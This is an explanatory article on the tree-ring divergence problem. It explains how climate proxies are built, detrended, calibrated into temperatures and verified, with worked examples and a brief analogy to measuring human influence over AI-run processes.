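# Proxy Calibration Failure: The Tree-Ring Divergence Problem and Indicators of Human Influence

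## What climate proxies are and what went wrong with some tree rings

The divergence problem is a mismatch between tree rings and thermometer readings. Trees in the cold forests of the far north grow more in warm summers than in cool ones, so climate scientists use old wood from these forests to estimate summer temperatures in centuries that had no weather stations. After about 1960, thermometer readings rose in parts of the far north, but some tree-ring records from the same regions stayed flat or fell. Temperature estimates based only on those records would have missed the warming.

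Researchers first reported the mismatch in the mid-1990s, some thirty years after it began. *On the ‘Divergence Problem’ in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the early evidence and described two symptoms, which can occur together. One is trend divergence, in which rings and temperatures follow different trends over decades, even if the rings still distinguish warm summers from cool ones. The other is a loss of agreement between their year-to-year ups and downs. Many records show neither symptom. For example, the spruce record from the southern Rocky Mountains in *Lack of cold temperatures is driving recent high-summer warming* closely follows the recent rise in temperature.

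No one has conclusively explained the divergence, according to *Modelling non-stationary tree growth responses to global warming*, a report covering the period to September 2025 on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal. The project it describes sampled 69 forest sites in 17 countries to look for an explanation.

### Proxies and targets

A proxy is a measurable quantity that researchers use to estimate another quantity, called the target, that nobody measured directly. Climate researchers need proxies because widespread, reliable thermometer records cover only about 150 years, according to the US National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006). Corals, ice cores, lake mud, cave deposits and tree rings all serve as proxies for earlier temperatures. Tree rings have the advantage that each ring belongs to one known calendar year, so a researcher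 can compare it with that year's thermometer reading.

The instrumental period is the span of years with thermometer records. The National Research Council's *Statistical Background* (2006) describes the usual procedure, which splits this period in two. In calibration, the researcher uses one part to fit the relation between ring growth and temperature, which gives the number of degrees that correspond to a given amount of extra growth. In verification (statisticians often say validation), the researcher uses this relation to estimate temperatures in the other part from the rings alone, then compares the estimates with the thermometer readings. If the estimates are close enough, the researcher applies the same relation to rings that formed before thermometer records began.

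Proxies are also used outside climate science. People seldom measure human influence, meaning how much outcomes would differ if people had judged differently, but the number of people who work on a process or the number of documents with a human signature can stand in for it. These counts may be a fair guide while people do the work themselves, but once AI does it, the staff and signatures could remain while human influence shrinks. Tree rings are a well-studied example of a proxy that passed its tests and then, in some places, stopped tracking what it was used to measure.

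### Why trees at the cold edge of the forest record warmth

A tree needs warmth, water, light and nutrients, and whichever is in shortest supply, called the limiting factor, controls how much it grows. Near the treeline, the highest or most northerly ground where trees can live, the limiting factor is usually summer warmth. The National Research Council's *Tree Rings* (2006) cites a researcher who tracked air temperature and the stem size of pines in the Alps over two growing seasons and found that the trunks stopped expanding whenever the air fell below 5°C. In cold regions of Europe and North America, conifers form most of each ring between May and early August, so the ring mainly records summer conditions.

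The same chapter quotes a rule of thumb that one extra degree in a cool northern climate may raise plant productivity by about 10 percent, provided that water or nutrients do not become limiting. The link between warmth and growth therefore lasts only as long as warmth remains the scarce input.

In a dry place water is scarce instead, and the rings follow moisture. A hot summer there can leave a narrow ring, because heat dries the soil. Scots pine shows both patterns. Homfeld, Reinig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond maximum density*, note that drought limits it in the south of its range and cold limits it in the north and at high elevations. They add that researchers have therefore used it to reconstruct temperature in some places and drought or rainfall in others.

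A single ring doesn't show which factor determined its size. Researchers must infer that from where the tree stood, so the choice of site matters a great deal. Under field guidelines, they should select sites and trees by criteria fixed in advance, favouring remote stands where trees grow far apart and compete little, and excluding trees with signs of fire, insects, grazing or logging.

Even a well-chosen tree records climate imprecisely. *Removing the no-analogue bias in modern accelerated tree growth* describes tree rings as "multichannel recorders" that combine many processes into one value, and reports that a single climate variable rarely explains more than half of the variation. Explaining half corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, since the explained share is the square of the correlation.

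### Ring width, density and blue intensity

Ring width is the easiest property to measure, and most studies use it. In a conifer ring, the wood that forms early in the season is pale and has thin cell walls, while the latewood, which forms towards the end, is darker and denser. Maximum latewood density (MXD) is the highest density within the year's ring, which laboratories read from X-ray images. Measuring it takes more time than measuring width and needs specialised equipment.

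Measuring density is expensive, but it gives a clearer temperature signal than measuring width. Late in the growing season, a tree thickens the walls of cells it has already made, and their final thickness depends strongly on summer temperature. In *Beech latewood density as a proxy for temperature reconstruction*, Verschuren, Matskovsky and colleagues (2026) call conifer density the "gold standard" for estimating past summer temperatures year by year. In *Signals and memory in tree-ring width and density data*, Esper, Schneider and colleagues (2015) compared both measures at 11 sites across the Northern Hemisphere. On average, local June–August temperature had a correlation of 0.55 with density and 0.33 with width, or very roughly 30 percent of the variation against 11 percent. They consider these figures conservative, partly because they used the same three months for every site. The match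 can be much closer at single sites. Homfeld and colleagues found correlations of 0.7 or a little higher for Scots pine density in northern Sweden and Scotland.

Another weakness of ring width is that it depends partly on earlier summers. In a good summer, a tree stores starch and sugar that it can use for growth the following year, and it grows needles that keep working for several seasons. Density depends less on those reserves and more directly on the temperature while the cell walls thicken.

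Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, measures this. Summer temperatures are somewhat autocorrelated, so an ideal proxy would be autocorrelated to the same degree. Esper and colleagues calculated autocorrelation since 1850 for gaps of one to ten years. Values for local summer temperatures ranged from 0.23 to 0.13, and those for ring density were close, at 0.22 to 0.09. Values for ring width ranged from 0.56 to 0.22 with the processing method that best preserves slow changes.

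Volcanic eruptions show how the extra memory affects temperature estimates. A large eruption can abruptly cool the following summers by throwing sunlight-scattering particles into the upper atmosphere. Across 29 eruptions, Esper and colleagues found that the response in ring width lasted two to three years longer than the response in density, and that ring width also understated the cooling in years with thermometer records. *Lunar eclipses illuminate timing and climate impact of medieval volcanism* therefore treats density as the better measure for dating and quantifying such cooling, but notes that relatively few density records extend back before 1300.

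A tree-ring measure can respond quickly to each summer and still drift from thermometer records over decades. In the largest survey that D'Arrigo and colleagues reviewed, the divergence was clearest in wood density, even though density is less affected by conditions in earlier years.

Blue intensity is a cheaper optical substitute for density. The laboratory scans the polished wood, often on an ordinary flatbed scanner, and measures how much blue light the latewood reflects. Dense latewood reflects less. Resin also colours the wood, so laboratories often dissolve it out first. In Scotland, a series that combines blue intensity with ring width has given estimates of July and August temperatures for more than 800 years. The thesis *Tangled Up in Blue* finds the method effective, but not quite a match for X-ray density over long time scales. This weakness matters for studying trend divergence,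 which is a slow change.

The rule that only trees at the cold margin record temperature has at least one exception. Verschuren and colleagues took cores from 121 beeches in a lowland forest near Brussels, an unfavourable setting by textbook reasoning. Ring width was only weakly related to climate, but the average density of the last fifth of each ring correlated at 0.73 with the May–September temperature recorded from 1833 to 2022 at a weather station 7 km away. Two measurements of the same ring can thus depend on different things, so researchers have to establish separately what each one reflects.

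### The assumption that the relation held in the past

Every estimate of temperature before thermometers rests on the uniformitarian assumption that the relation between proxy and temperature seen in the calibration years also held at other times. The National Research Council calls the statistical version of this assumption stationarity. It allows both the climate and tree growth to change, as long as the relation between them stays the same, so that identical rings from 1300 and 1950 indicate the same temperature.

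Suppose that during the calibration years, tree growth rose 10 percent with each half degree of warming, but that in some earlier century a shortage of water limited growth, so the same 10 percent rise took a full degree. The reconstruction would then show every warm spell of that century at half its true size, and the error might not be detectable from the rings alone.

The National Research Council accepts that limiting factors governed tree growth in the past as they do now, but points out that the role of each factor at a given site or across a region could change over time. Warming alone can cause such a change. *Extreme Growth Increments Reveal Local and Regional Climatic Signals* describes Alaskan trees in which rising temperature caused drought stress, so that precipitation replaced temperature as the limiting factor.

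Verification can't catch this in the years when researchers most need the proxy, because checking a ring against a temperature requires a thermometer reading. Where readings exist, researchers have little need for the ring. For a year like 1300 there are none, so they rely on the ring without being able to test it.

The test is also weaker for slow changes than for year-to-year ones. A 150-year record allows 150 yearly comparisons of summer warmth with ring density, but it contains only three separate half-centuries, and calibration uses up part of those. This is why the National Research Council warns that the thermometer record gives very little information for verifying slow changes. When past ring values also lie outside the range of the calibration years, it advises that the relation between rings and temperature must rest on scientific grounds, which for trees means understanding what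 limits their growth.

The problem is worse because the trees with the best temperature signal tend to grow in remote northern or mountain country. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that weather stations in the far north are few, have short records and often sit well below the trees, where conditions can differ. It is rare to have nearly two centuries of readings close by, as there are for the Belgian beeches.

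Two recent cases suggest that a proxy with a good past record can still become unreliable. *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* reports a correlation of 0.8 between density in Swiss larches and thermometer readings, very high for a living proxy, but from 2010 onwards density no longer follows the warming. Homfeld and colleagues found something similar in northern Sweden with a less familiar measure, the minimum density within each ring, which fell when July was warm, with a correlation of −0.53 since 1902. The relation was fairly stable for about sixty years, so a researcher testing it in 1980 would have had little reason to distrust it. It then weakened abruptly from the mid-1980s, while maximum density in the same trees held mostly steady.

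It is also possible that the calibration years are unusual. *Removing the no-analogue bias in modern accelerated tree growth* points out that modern trees, unlike medieval ones, grow with very high levels of carbon dioxide in the air and with sulphur and nitrogen from pollution falling on the soil. If northern trees stop following temperature whenever summers become warm enough, they may have done so in earlier warm centuries, and estimates for those centuries could be too low. If the cause is instead peculiar to the late twentieth century, older rings remain usable, although calibration still has to deal with the affected decades. D'Arrigo and colleagues lean towards a recent, human cause, but they call the evidence limited. There are no thermometer records from the earlier warm centuries to settle the question.

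## From wood samples to a growth record

To compare tree rings with thermometer records, researchers first combine ring measurements from a few dozen wood samples into one dated series, called a chronology. The chronology is the year-by-year average of the measurements after detrending, which removes the growth trend caused by each tree's age and size. Most of the work is routine, but detrending is hard because a slow change in climate can produce the same trend.

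### Dating and measuring the rings

At a suitable site, researchers drill thin cores from living trees, often two per tree. Sheppard (2010), in *Dendroclimatology*, says they usually sample 20 or more trees. Esper and Gärtner, in *Interpretation of tree-ring chronologies*, recommend at least ten, but say fewer samples are enough where the trees' growth varies closely together.

Counting inwards from the bark doesn't reliably date the rings, since a tree can skip a ring in a very bad year. Researchers therefore match the sequence of wide and narrow rings across many trees, a method called crossdating. Cook and Kairiukstis's *Methods of Dendrochronology* traces its first test to 1904, when the astronomer Andrew Ellicott Douglass recognised a ring pattern in a stump and worked out the year the tree was felled. The man who had cleared the land confirmed the date.

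Crossdating also works on wood of unknown age. Douglass matched beams from two ruined Native American settlements, Aztec and Pueblo Bonito, and found that Aztec was 40 to 45 years younger, though he could not yet give a calendar date for either. Researchers use the same method to link living trees to old logs with overlapping ring patterns, which extends some chronologies back several thousand years.

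The researcher then measures the width or density of every ring and checks each tree against the average of the others. Software filters out slow changes so that only year-to-year patterns are compared. A poor match may mean a misdated ring, but some trees grow differently from their neighbours. Esper and Gärtner note that researchers generally drop such trees if most of the others agree, even when the reason is unknown. Some of the agreement in a finished chronology therefore results from selection.

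### Why the age trend has to go

Rings usually get narrower as a tree ages, because the tree spreads a similar amount of new wood around an ever thicker trunk. A trunk that adds 10 square centimetres to its cross-section every year forms a ring about 3.2 mm wide when its radius is 5 cm, but only 0.8 mm wide when its radius is 20 cm. Maximum latewood density also usually declines slightly with age.

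If a researcher averaged the raw ring widths of living trees, the average would fall for centuries as the trees grew old together, as if the summers were getting colder. Esper, Frank and Luterbacher (2007), in *On Selected Issues and Challenges in Dendroclimatology*, point out that the effects of aging and cooling are hardest to separate when the climate really did cool, as it did between the warm medieval period and the colder centuries of the Little Ice Age.

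No general formula gives the right age trend for a particular tree. Esper and Gärtner report that old junipers in the Karakoram mountains show almost no age trend, although the geometry of a widening trunk suggests they should. Researchers have to estimate the trend from the same rings that contain the climate signal.

### Fitting a curve to each tree

The traditional method fits a smooth curve to each tree's ring widths and treats the curve as the growth expected from age alone. Dividing the measured width by the expected width gives an index. An index of 1.10 means the tree grew 10 percent more than expected that year.

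Researchers choose among several kinds of curve:

- The negative exponential, G = a·e^(−bt) + k, where t is the tree's age, falls steeply at first and then levels off at k.
- The Hugershoff curve, G = a·t^b·e^(−ct), can first rise to a peak, as growth does in many young trees, and then fall.
- A smoothing spline has no fixed shape. It bends to follow the measurements, and the researcher sets its stiffness.

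A very flexible spline can dip towards a single year of poor growth, which makes growth in the years on either side look better than it was. Stiffer curves avoid this, but any fitted curve follows slow changes in the measurements, whatever their cause.

In an invented example, a tree starts growing in 1900. In a steady climate, its ring width would fall in a straight line from 2.0 mm to 1.0 mm by 2000. But summers warm throughout the century, which makes each ring wider than it would have been, by an amount that grows each year and reaches 0.2 mm in 2000. A researcher who has only the measured widths fits a straight line to them.

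| Year | Width in a steady climate (mm) | Added by warming (mm) | Measured width (mm) | Fitted line (mm) | Index obtained | Correct index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1950 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 2000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The line fits perfectly, so the index is 1.00 in every year. By 2000 warming had raised growth by 20 percent, but the index shows none of that increase. Because the fit is perfect, the researcher has no reason to suspect a problem.

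Many researchers refuse to fit rising curves, because ring width doesn't normally increase with age. If a tree's rings widen, these researchers use a horizontal line instead, which preserves the rise. This rule doesn't help in the example, where the measured widths still fall. A horizontal line can also hide warming. If a tree's rings would have narrowed from 1.2 to 1.0 mm, but warming kept them at 1.2 mm, the index is again 1.00 throughout. Esper, Büntgen and Torbenson (2026), in *Warming-induced positive age trends challenge MXD detrending*, describe this problem in density records from spruces in the Harz mountains of northern Germany.

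The loss of a long-term trend also occurs with many trees and fitted curves. In *A "signal-free" approach to dendroclimatic standardisation*, Melvin and Briffa (2008) simulated 101 trees between 100 and 300 years old and raised their growth gradually by 20 percent between 1900 and 2000. After detrending with negative exponential curves, the chronology stayed at about 1.0 for its whole length. When they added a 40-year cycle to the same trees, the chronology showed it with the correct timing and size.

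They also altered measurements from 100 real pines at Luosto in northern Finland, halving the width of every ring formed after 1920. Over the last 30 years of the record, the average raw widths of the altered and unaltered trees differed by a factor of two. After standard detrending, the two chronologies were at nearly the same level.

### The segment length curse

Fitting a separate curve to each tree also removes differences between centuries. If one tree lived entirely in a cold century and another entirely in a warm one, both sets of indices will still average about 1, because the method compares each tree with its own typical growth. The combined record therefore will not show that one century was warmer than the other.

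*The 'segment length curse' in long tree-ring chronology development for palaeoclimatic studies* (Cook, Briffa and colleagues, 1995) gave this problem its name. The length of the individual series, or segments, limits the slowest climate change that a chronology can show. A 1,000-year chronology built from overlapping 500-year segments can show changes lasting at most 500 years, and adding thousands of years of similar segments doesn't raise the limit. The practical limit is lower, and Cook and colleagues suggest about 100 years for a 300-year chronology of living trees.

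They tested the idea on a 2,757-year ring-width series from a single bristlecone pine in California. They cut the series at random into many overlapping segments, detrended each one and averaged them back together. The table gives the correlation between the result and the original series for fluctuations with periods longer than about 200 years.

| Segment length | Only the average removed | Falling or level line removed | Any straight line removed |
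|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 500 years | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 200 years | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.37 |

The 0.69 figure excludes the first 250 years, which detrending had badly distorted; including them lowers it to 0.21. In the worst case, with 200-year segments, the slow changes in the rebuilt record tended to run opposite to the real ones. Even the mildest treatment, subtracting only each segment's average, shrank the slow variation in that record to 18 percent of its original size. The faster variations were almost the same in every version. Cook and colleagues don't assume that climate caused all the slow changes in this pine, and they don't need to, because the test requires only a known signal to recover.

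A record built from short segments can therefore match thermometer readings well from year to year and still lack the century-scale changes that researchers most want to know about. Tree-ring chronologies may also contain too much slow climate variation. McPartland (2024) notes that studies disagree about how well tree rings represent this variation, and cites one that found too much.

### End effects and the signal-free method

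Fitting a curve removes less of a recent warming from an older tree's record, but it can distort the rest of that record. Suppose another tree started growing in 1700. Without extra growth, its rings would have narrowed steadily from 2.0 to 1.0 mm by 2000, but after 1900 it received the same extra growth as the young tree. This extra growth raises the recent end of the best-fitting line and lowers its early end.

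The indices are 1.02 in 1700, 0.96 in 1900 and 1.08 in 2000. They should be 1.00, 1.00 and 1.20. The record keeps part of the modern rise but also shows a false decline before 1900.

Such errors are largest near the ends of a chronology. In the middle of a long chronology they partly cancel, because the same calendar year falls early in some trees' lives and late in others'. At the modern end they add up, because the series from living trees all stop at about the same date. Thermometer readings also come from this period, so the distortion affects the years researchers use for calibration. When Melvin and Briffa raised growth in their simulated trees by 20 percent from 1950 onwards, the chronology jumped in 1950 and then sank below its long-term average, although growth was still 20 percent higher. They suggest this may explain part of the divergence.

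Their remedy, the signal-free method, tries to take the shared climate signal out of the measurements before fitting the curves:

1. Detrend the trees in the ordinary way and average them into a first chronology.
2. Divide each tree's measurements by that chronology, which leaves an estimate of how the tree would have grown in an average climate.
3. Fit new curves to these adjusted measurements.
4. Divide the original measurements by the new curves and average the results into a new chronology.
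5. Repeat from step 2 until the chronology stops changing.

At three sites in Canada and Finland, this took between 11 and 27 rounds. Later users often combine the method with age-dependent splines, which are flexible in a tree's early years, when growth changes quickly, and stiffer later.

The method recovered most of the difference between the altered and unaltered Luosto pines, but it can't establish the overall slope of a chronology, because many chronologies with different slopes pass its test equally well. Melvin and Briffa conclude that, even with this correction, flexible curves fitted to individual trees aren't suitable for studying twentieth-century warming. Esper and colleagues ran the method on the Harz spruces and found that the slow trend depended on which of the software's many options they chose, with no clear way to justify one choice in advance.

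### One growth curve for all the trees

Homfeld (2024) describes regional curve standardization (RCS) as a widely applied remedy for the segment length curse. The researcher lines up the trees by age instead of calendar year and averages the rings of each age, so all the tenth rings are averaged together. If the trees lived in many different centuries, their tenth rings formed in both warm and cold years, and the effect of climate largely averages out. The researcher then smooths these averages into one curve of expected growth by age and divides every tree's measurements by it.

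In the first example, a curve based on trees from many centuries would fall from 2.0 to 1.0 mm over a hundred years. Dividing the young tree's widths by this curve gives the correct indices of 1.00, 1.07 and 1.20. A tree that grew well throughout a warm century can have an average index above 1, so the record preserves differences between centuries.

The choice of method can change a record considerably. In *Trees tell of past climates*, Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues made two 1,000-year summer temperature records for the northern Urals from the same density measurements. The version made with regional curve standardization (RCS) showed much more variation from century to century than the version with a separate curve for each tree. Thermometer records were too short to show whether the extra variation was real.

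RCS assumes that trees of the same kind and region share one unchanging growth curve. *Extracting long‐period climate fluctuations from tree‐ring chronologies* presents evidence against this for pines near the forest limit, where changes in how close together the trees grew appear to have biased the indices. The method needs many trees because a shared curve fits each one less closely. It also needs the age of each ring, which the researcher has to estimate if the core missed the tree's centre or the centre has rotted.

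The most important requirement is a mix of ages in every period, and sampling only the oldest living trees violates it. Their long series help against the segment length curse, and Cook and colleagues recommend using the longest series available. But if the trees are all of similar age, the age of their rings rises with the calendar year. In the 30 longest series from the Harz, the average ring age ranged from 23 to 195 years between 1839 and 2020. Almost all the rings from old age formed in recent warm years, so RCS removes some of the warming signal as if it were a normal effect of age.

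Esper and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding rings from before age 50 and after age 140, which narrowed the range of average ages to 51–131 years. The underlying difficulty remained because all the wood dated from after 1809, when the climate mostly warmed. A long chronology that includes dead wood from many centuries gives a much better curve.

Adding younger living trees can create another error. The oldest trees in a forest often grow slowly. If the early part of a record contains only these trees and faster-growing ones join later, a single curve gives low indices early and high indices late. The chronology then shows a rise that climate didn't cause.

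A newer approach estimates the age trends and the shared climate signal together, instead of removing the age trends first. Steinschneider, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical regression models for dendroclimatic standardization and climate reconstruction*, tried it on 247 living and long-dead pines from northern Sweden. It predicted temperatures held back from the fitting clearly better than methods that fit a separate curve to each tree, and about as well as a signal-free version of RCS. But it and the signal-free method gave different results for the years before thermometers, where no such test is possible.

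The choice of detrending method mostly affects the slow changes in a chronology. Esper and colleagues detrended the Harz data in six ways and compared the year-to-year changes in each chronology with those in April–September temperature. The correlations were all between 0.786 and 0.789, but the long-term trends differed widely.

### Averaging the trees and checking their agreement

The last step is to average the indices for each calendar year. Averaging cancels peculiarities of individual trees, such as damage to a branch, and leaves the variation they share. Briffa and colleagues note that averaging works less well for slow changes than for fast ones, which is another reason to trust the slow changes in a chronology less. Frank (2006) explains that averaging fewer series changes the size of the fluctuations, so the early part of a record, where few trees survive, can look more variable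 without any change in climate.

The usual check on agreement is the expressed population signal (EPS), which Wigley, Briffa and Jones (1984), in *On the average value of correlated time series*, introduced. It estimates how closely the average of the sampled trees would match the average of an unlimited number of trees from the same population:

EPS = n·r / ((n − 1)·r + 1)

Here n is the number of trees and r is the average correlation between the indices of different trees. With ten trees and a correlation of 0.3, EPS is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. By custom, researchers look for an EPS of at least 0.85, which takes 51 trees at a correlation of 0.1, 14 at 0.3, and 6 at 0.5. They often cut off the early part of a chronology where EPS falls below 0.85.

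A high EPS doesn't prove that a chronology is a good temperature record, because adding trees raises EPS even if they agree only weakly. Buras, van der Maaten and colleagues warn in *Tuning the voices of a choir* (2015) that if trees at one site respond to different influences, maximising EPS can make a climate reconstruction worse. The documentation for *rwi.stats.running*, a function in the common tree-ring program dplR, cites a recommendation to use subsample signal strength instead of EPS to decide where to cut off a record. This measure estimates how well the few trees in an early period represent the full sample.

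Neither measure can detect warming that detrending has removed, because both only compare the trees' detrended series with one another. If every tree in a forest were like the one that started growing in 1900, and all responded alike to each warm or cool summer, the forest's EPS would be close to 1, but its chronology would still show no warming.

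## How ring data are converted into degrees and tested

Researchers convert a finished chronology into degrees by calibrating it against a target, such as mean June–August temperature at the nearest weather station. They can use several formulas, which give the same warm summers but can give estimates of how warm those summers were that differ by a factor of two.

### Three conversion formulas

Let P be the chronology's value in a given year and T the temperature. Both are anomalies, meaning differences from the series' own average over the calibration years. The standard deviations s_P and s_T measure how widely the two series vary, and r is the correlation between them. Researchers calculate the estimated temperature, T̂, in one of three ways:

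- Direct regression: T̂ = r·(s_T/s_P)·P. The researcher regresses temperature on the proxy, which means finding the straight line that predicts temperature from ring values with the smallest average squared error.
- Scaling: T̂ = (s_T/s_P)·P. The researcher stretches or shrinks the chronology until its mean and variance match those of the target.
- Inverted regression: T̂ = P/λ, where λ = r·s_P/s_T. The researcher regresses the proxy on temperature, P = λT + noise, and then solves for T.

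The word "inverse" can refer to either direction of regression. The National Research Council uses "inverse regression" to mean regressing the proxy on temperature. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (Schofield, Barker and colleagues, 2015) uses "inverse calibration" to mean regressing temperature on the proxy.

Each of the three methods multiplies the same ring values by a different constant, so every version has the same correlation with the thermometer readings. A researcher can't use that correlation to choose between them.

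Consider a summer that was really 1.5 °C warmer than the calibration average, at a site where the correlation is 0.7. In such summers the chronology's average value is λT, or r·(s_P/s_T)·T. Putting this into the three formulas cancels the standard deviations and gives these average estimates:

- direct regression: r²·T = 0.49 × 1.5 = 0.74 °C
- scaling: r·T = 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 °C
- inverted regression: T = 1.5 °C

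Only inverted regression gives the right answer on average, but it also magnifies the noise, which is everything other than temperature that affects the ring. The noise in P has a standard deviation of s_P·√(1 − r²), and each formula multiplies the noise by the same constant as the temperature signal. The table assumes summer temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C. Its last column gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of the error, over the calibration years.

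| Method | Average estimate when the truth is 1.5 °C | Noise in one year's estimate | Typical error over all calibration years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 0.74 °C | 0.50 °C | 0.71 °C |
| Scaling | 1.05 °C | 0.71 °C | 0.77 °C |
| Inverted regression | 1.50 °C | 1.02 °C | 1.02 °C |

### Loss of variance

Direct regression has the smallest typical error, but its estimates vary too little, with only a fraction r² of the real variance (49 percent in this example). This happens because a dense ring can result from a warm summer, some other favourable influence, or both, so the best guess for any one dense ring is a summer less warm than the ring alone would suggest. *Correcting for signal attenuation* treats this as a standard problem of measurement error, in which noise in the predictor flattens the fitted line.

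The National Research Council describes a test by Zorita and von Storch, who used a climate model's simulated temperatures as a known history. They took the temperatures at the locations of real proxies, added random noise and tried to recover the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere. The reconstruction varied less than the known history, and adding more noise reduced its variation further.

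The Council doesn't regard this as a mistake. If past years resemble the calibration years, direct regression gives the most precise estimates, and stretching those estimates to restore the lost variance makes them less accurate. But researchers often study periods unlike the calibration years. In the example above, inverted regression has a smaller typical error than direct regression for a single summer when the real anomaly exceeds about 1.7 °C.

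Averaging over many years also favours inverted regression. Suppose 25 summers in a row were 1.5 °C warmer than average, and the noise is independent from year to year. Averaging the 25 estimates divides the noise by five, to 0.10 °C for direct regression and 0.20 °C for inverted regression. Direct regression still underestimates the warmth by about 0.75 °C, because averaging doesn't reduce bias. If the noise carries over from one year to the next, as it does in ring width, it averages out more slowly.

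Christiansen and Ljungqvist (2012), in *The extra-tropical Northern Hemisphere temperature in the last two millennia*, built their method on this trade-off. They regress each proxy on its local temperature, divide the proxy by λ to get a noisy local estimate, and average these estimates. They argue that this direction makes physical sense because proxies respond to temperature, not the reverse. *Discussion of: A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies* (2011) likewise objects that regressing climate on proxies sacrifices too much for ease of calculation, since reconstruction extrapolates beyond the calibration climate and proxies respond to several aspects of climate.

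The averaging requires many proxies. Christiansen and Ljungqvist kept only those whose correlation with local temperature was positive and statistically significant, which left 47 of 91 for the period since 1500 and 16 of 32 for the past two millennia. The 95 percent uncertainty range for temperatures smoothed over 50 years was 0.4 °C wide with the larger set and 0.6 °C wide with the smaller one. They think these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation leaves out some sources of error.

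At a single site, inverted regression can give absurd results. Schofield and colleagues applied both inverted and direct regression to pine rings from Torneträsk in northern Sweden, using June–August temperatures measured at nearby Abisko from 1913 to 1995. Inverted regression put some earlier summers below 0 °C, although trees need roughly 4 or 5 °C during the growing season to survive. Direct regression gave believable temperatures, but the researchers don't consider this good evidence for the method. Direct regression pulls every estimate towards the average of the calibration years, so its results can look plausible even if the assumed relation between rings and temperature is wrong.

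Scaling avoids the loss of overall variance, but it still underestimates how warm or cold extreme years were, as the 1.05 °C figure shows, because it matches the combined variance of temperature signal and noise to the variance of temperature alone. Esper and Frank (2009), in *Divergence pitfalls in tree-ring research*, nevertheless recommend scaling as a way to reduce one problem with regression. Regression estimates fall short most when temperatures are far from the calibration mean, which in a warming century often happens at the recent end of the record. Regression can therefore open a gap between estimates and thermometer readings even if the trees' response to temperature hasn't changed.

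### Testing the formula on other years

A formula usually fits its calibration years better than other years, because the researcher chose its constants to suit those years. Briffa and colleagues warn that this is always a risk when the thermometer record is short and there are many possible predictors. With enough candidate chronologies, some combination will match a few decades of temperature by chance.

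Researchers verify the formula to guard against this. In a split-period test, they fit it to one half of the thermometer record and test it on the other, then swap the halves and repeat. They also compare the constants from the two fits, since a large difference suggests that the relation between rings and temperature has changed.

Two scores are common in these tests. Both compare the squared errors of the estimates with those of a constant guess. The reduction of error (RE) uses the average temperature of the calibration years as the guess, and the coefficient of efficiency (CE) uses the average temperature of the verification years:

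RE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / Σ(T − T_cal)²

CE = 1 − Σ(T − T̂)² / Σ(T − T_ver)²

Here T_cal and T_ver are the average temperatures of the calibration and verification periods, and the sums run over the verification years. Perfect estimates score 1, estimates only as good as the constant guess score 0, and worse ones score below 0, with no lower limit. CE is the harder test because its constant guess, T_ver, is the best one possible for the verification years. CE is therefore never higher than RE, and the gap widens as the difference between T_cal and T_ver grows.

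In the following invented case, the calibration mean is 0 °C and the later years are all warmer.

| Verification year | Observed (°C) | Estimated (°C) | Error (°C) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The squared errors add up to 0.90. Guessing 0 °C every year would give 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 1.00 = 2.16, so RE is 1 − 0.90/2.16, or 0.58. Guessing the verification mean of 0.7 °C would give only 0.20, so CE is 1 − 0.90/0.20, or −3.5. The correlation between estimates and observations is 0.8.

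The reconstruction's estimates are 0.45 °C too cold on average and capture little more than a third of the warming since the calibration period, but it would seem good if a researcher reported only the correlation and RE. The constant 0.45 °C offset accounts for 0.81 of the 0.90 in squared error. If the researcher could add 0.45 °C to every estimate, CE would rise to 0.55.

RE is high because the calibration mean is a poor guess for these years. Even a constant estimate of 0.25 °C, which contains no information about individual years, would have an RE of 0.53. The correlation is high because constant offsets and errors in scale don't affect it. The National Research Council gives an extreme example of a hypothetical reconstruction with a perfect correlation and a CE of −18.9.

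A high RE with a low CE can also result from the opposite failure. The Council describes reconstructions that get the change in average temperature between the calibration and verification periods roughly right but miss the variations within the verification period. The correlation is then low as well. Researchers therefore need the correlation and the average error, along with RE and CE, to work out what went wrong.

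RE and CE can also conflict for real reconstructions. *On the verification of climate reconstructions* (Bürger and Cubasch, 2006) discusses a reconstruction based on 22 proxies that reach back to 1400. Its RE was 0.42 for the calibration years, 1902–1980, and 0.51 for the verification years, 1854–1901, but its CE was −0.22. *Are temperature reconstructions regionally biased?* (2012) reports a similar conflict in a test with simulated climates. In one simulation, the verification RE of 21 reconstructions was mostly between 0 and 0.1, while CE was generally below −1.

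The Council suggests focusing less on whether a score passes some threshold and more on the uncertainty it implies in degrees. The root-mean-square error in the verification years can serve as the standard error of the reconstruction. In the worked case it is 0.47 °C, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly ±0.9 °C around each estimate. This range includes all four observed temperatures, but it extends equally in both directions even though all four estimates were too cold.

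### Annual agreement and slow agreement

Ring values and temperatures are both autocorrelated, so the hundred annual comparisons in a century of data aren't fully independent, but this usually reduces the effective sample size only modestly. If each year's temperature has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous year's, and each ring value a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, a hundred years are equivalent to about 82 independent years for estimating the correlation between the two series.

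Slow changes provide far fewer comparisons. The National Research Council estimates the number of independent values as twice the length of the record divided by the period of the variation. For variations lasting a decade or more, 45 years of verification data provide 2 × 45/10, or nine. A century provides only four values for variations lasting 50 years or more, which leaves two in each half of a split-period test.

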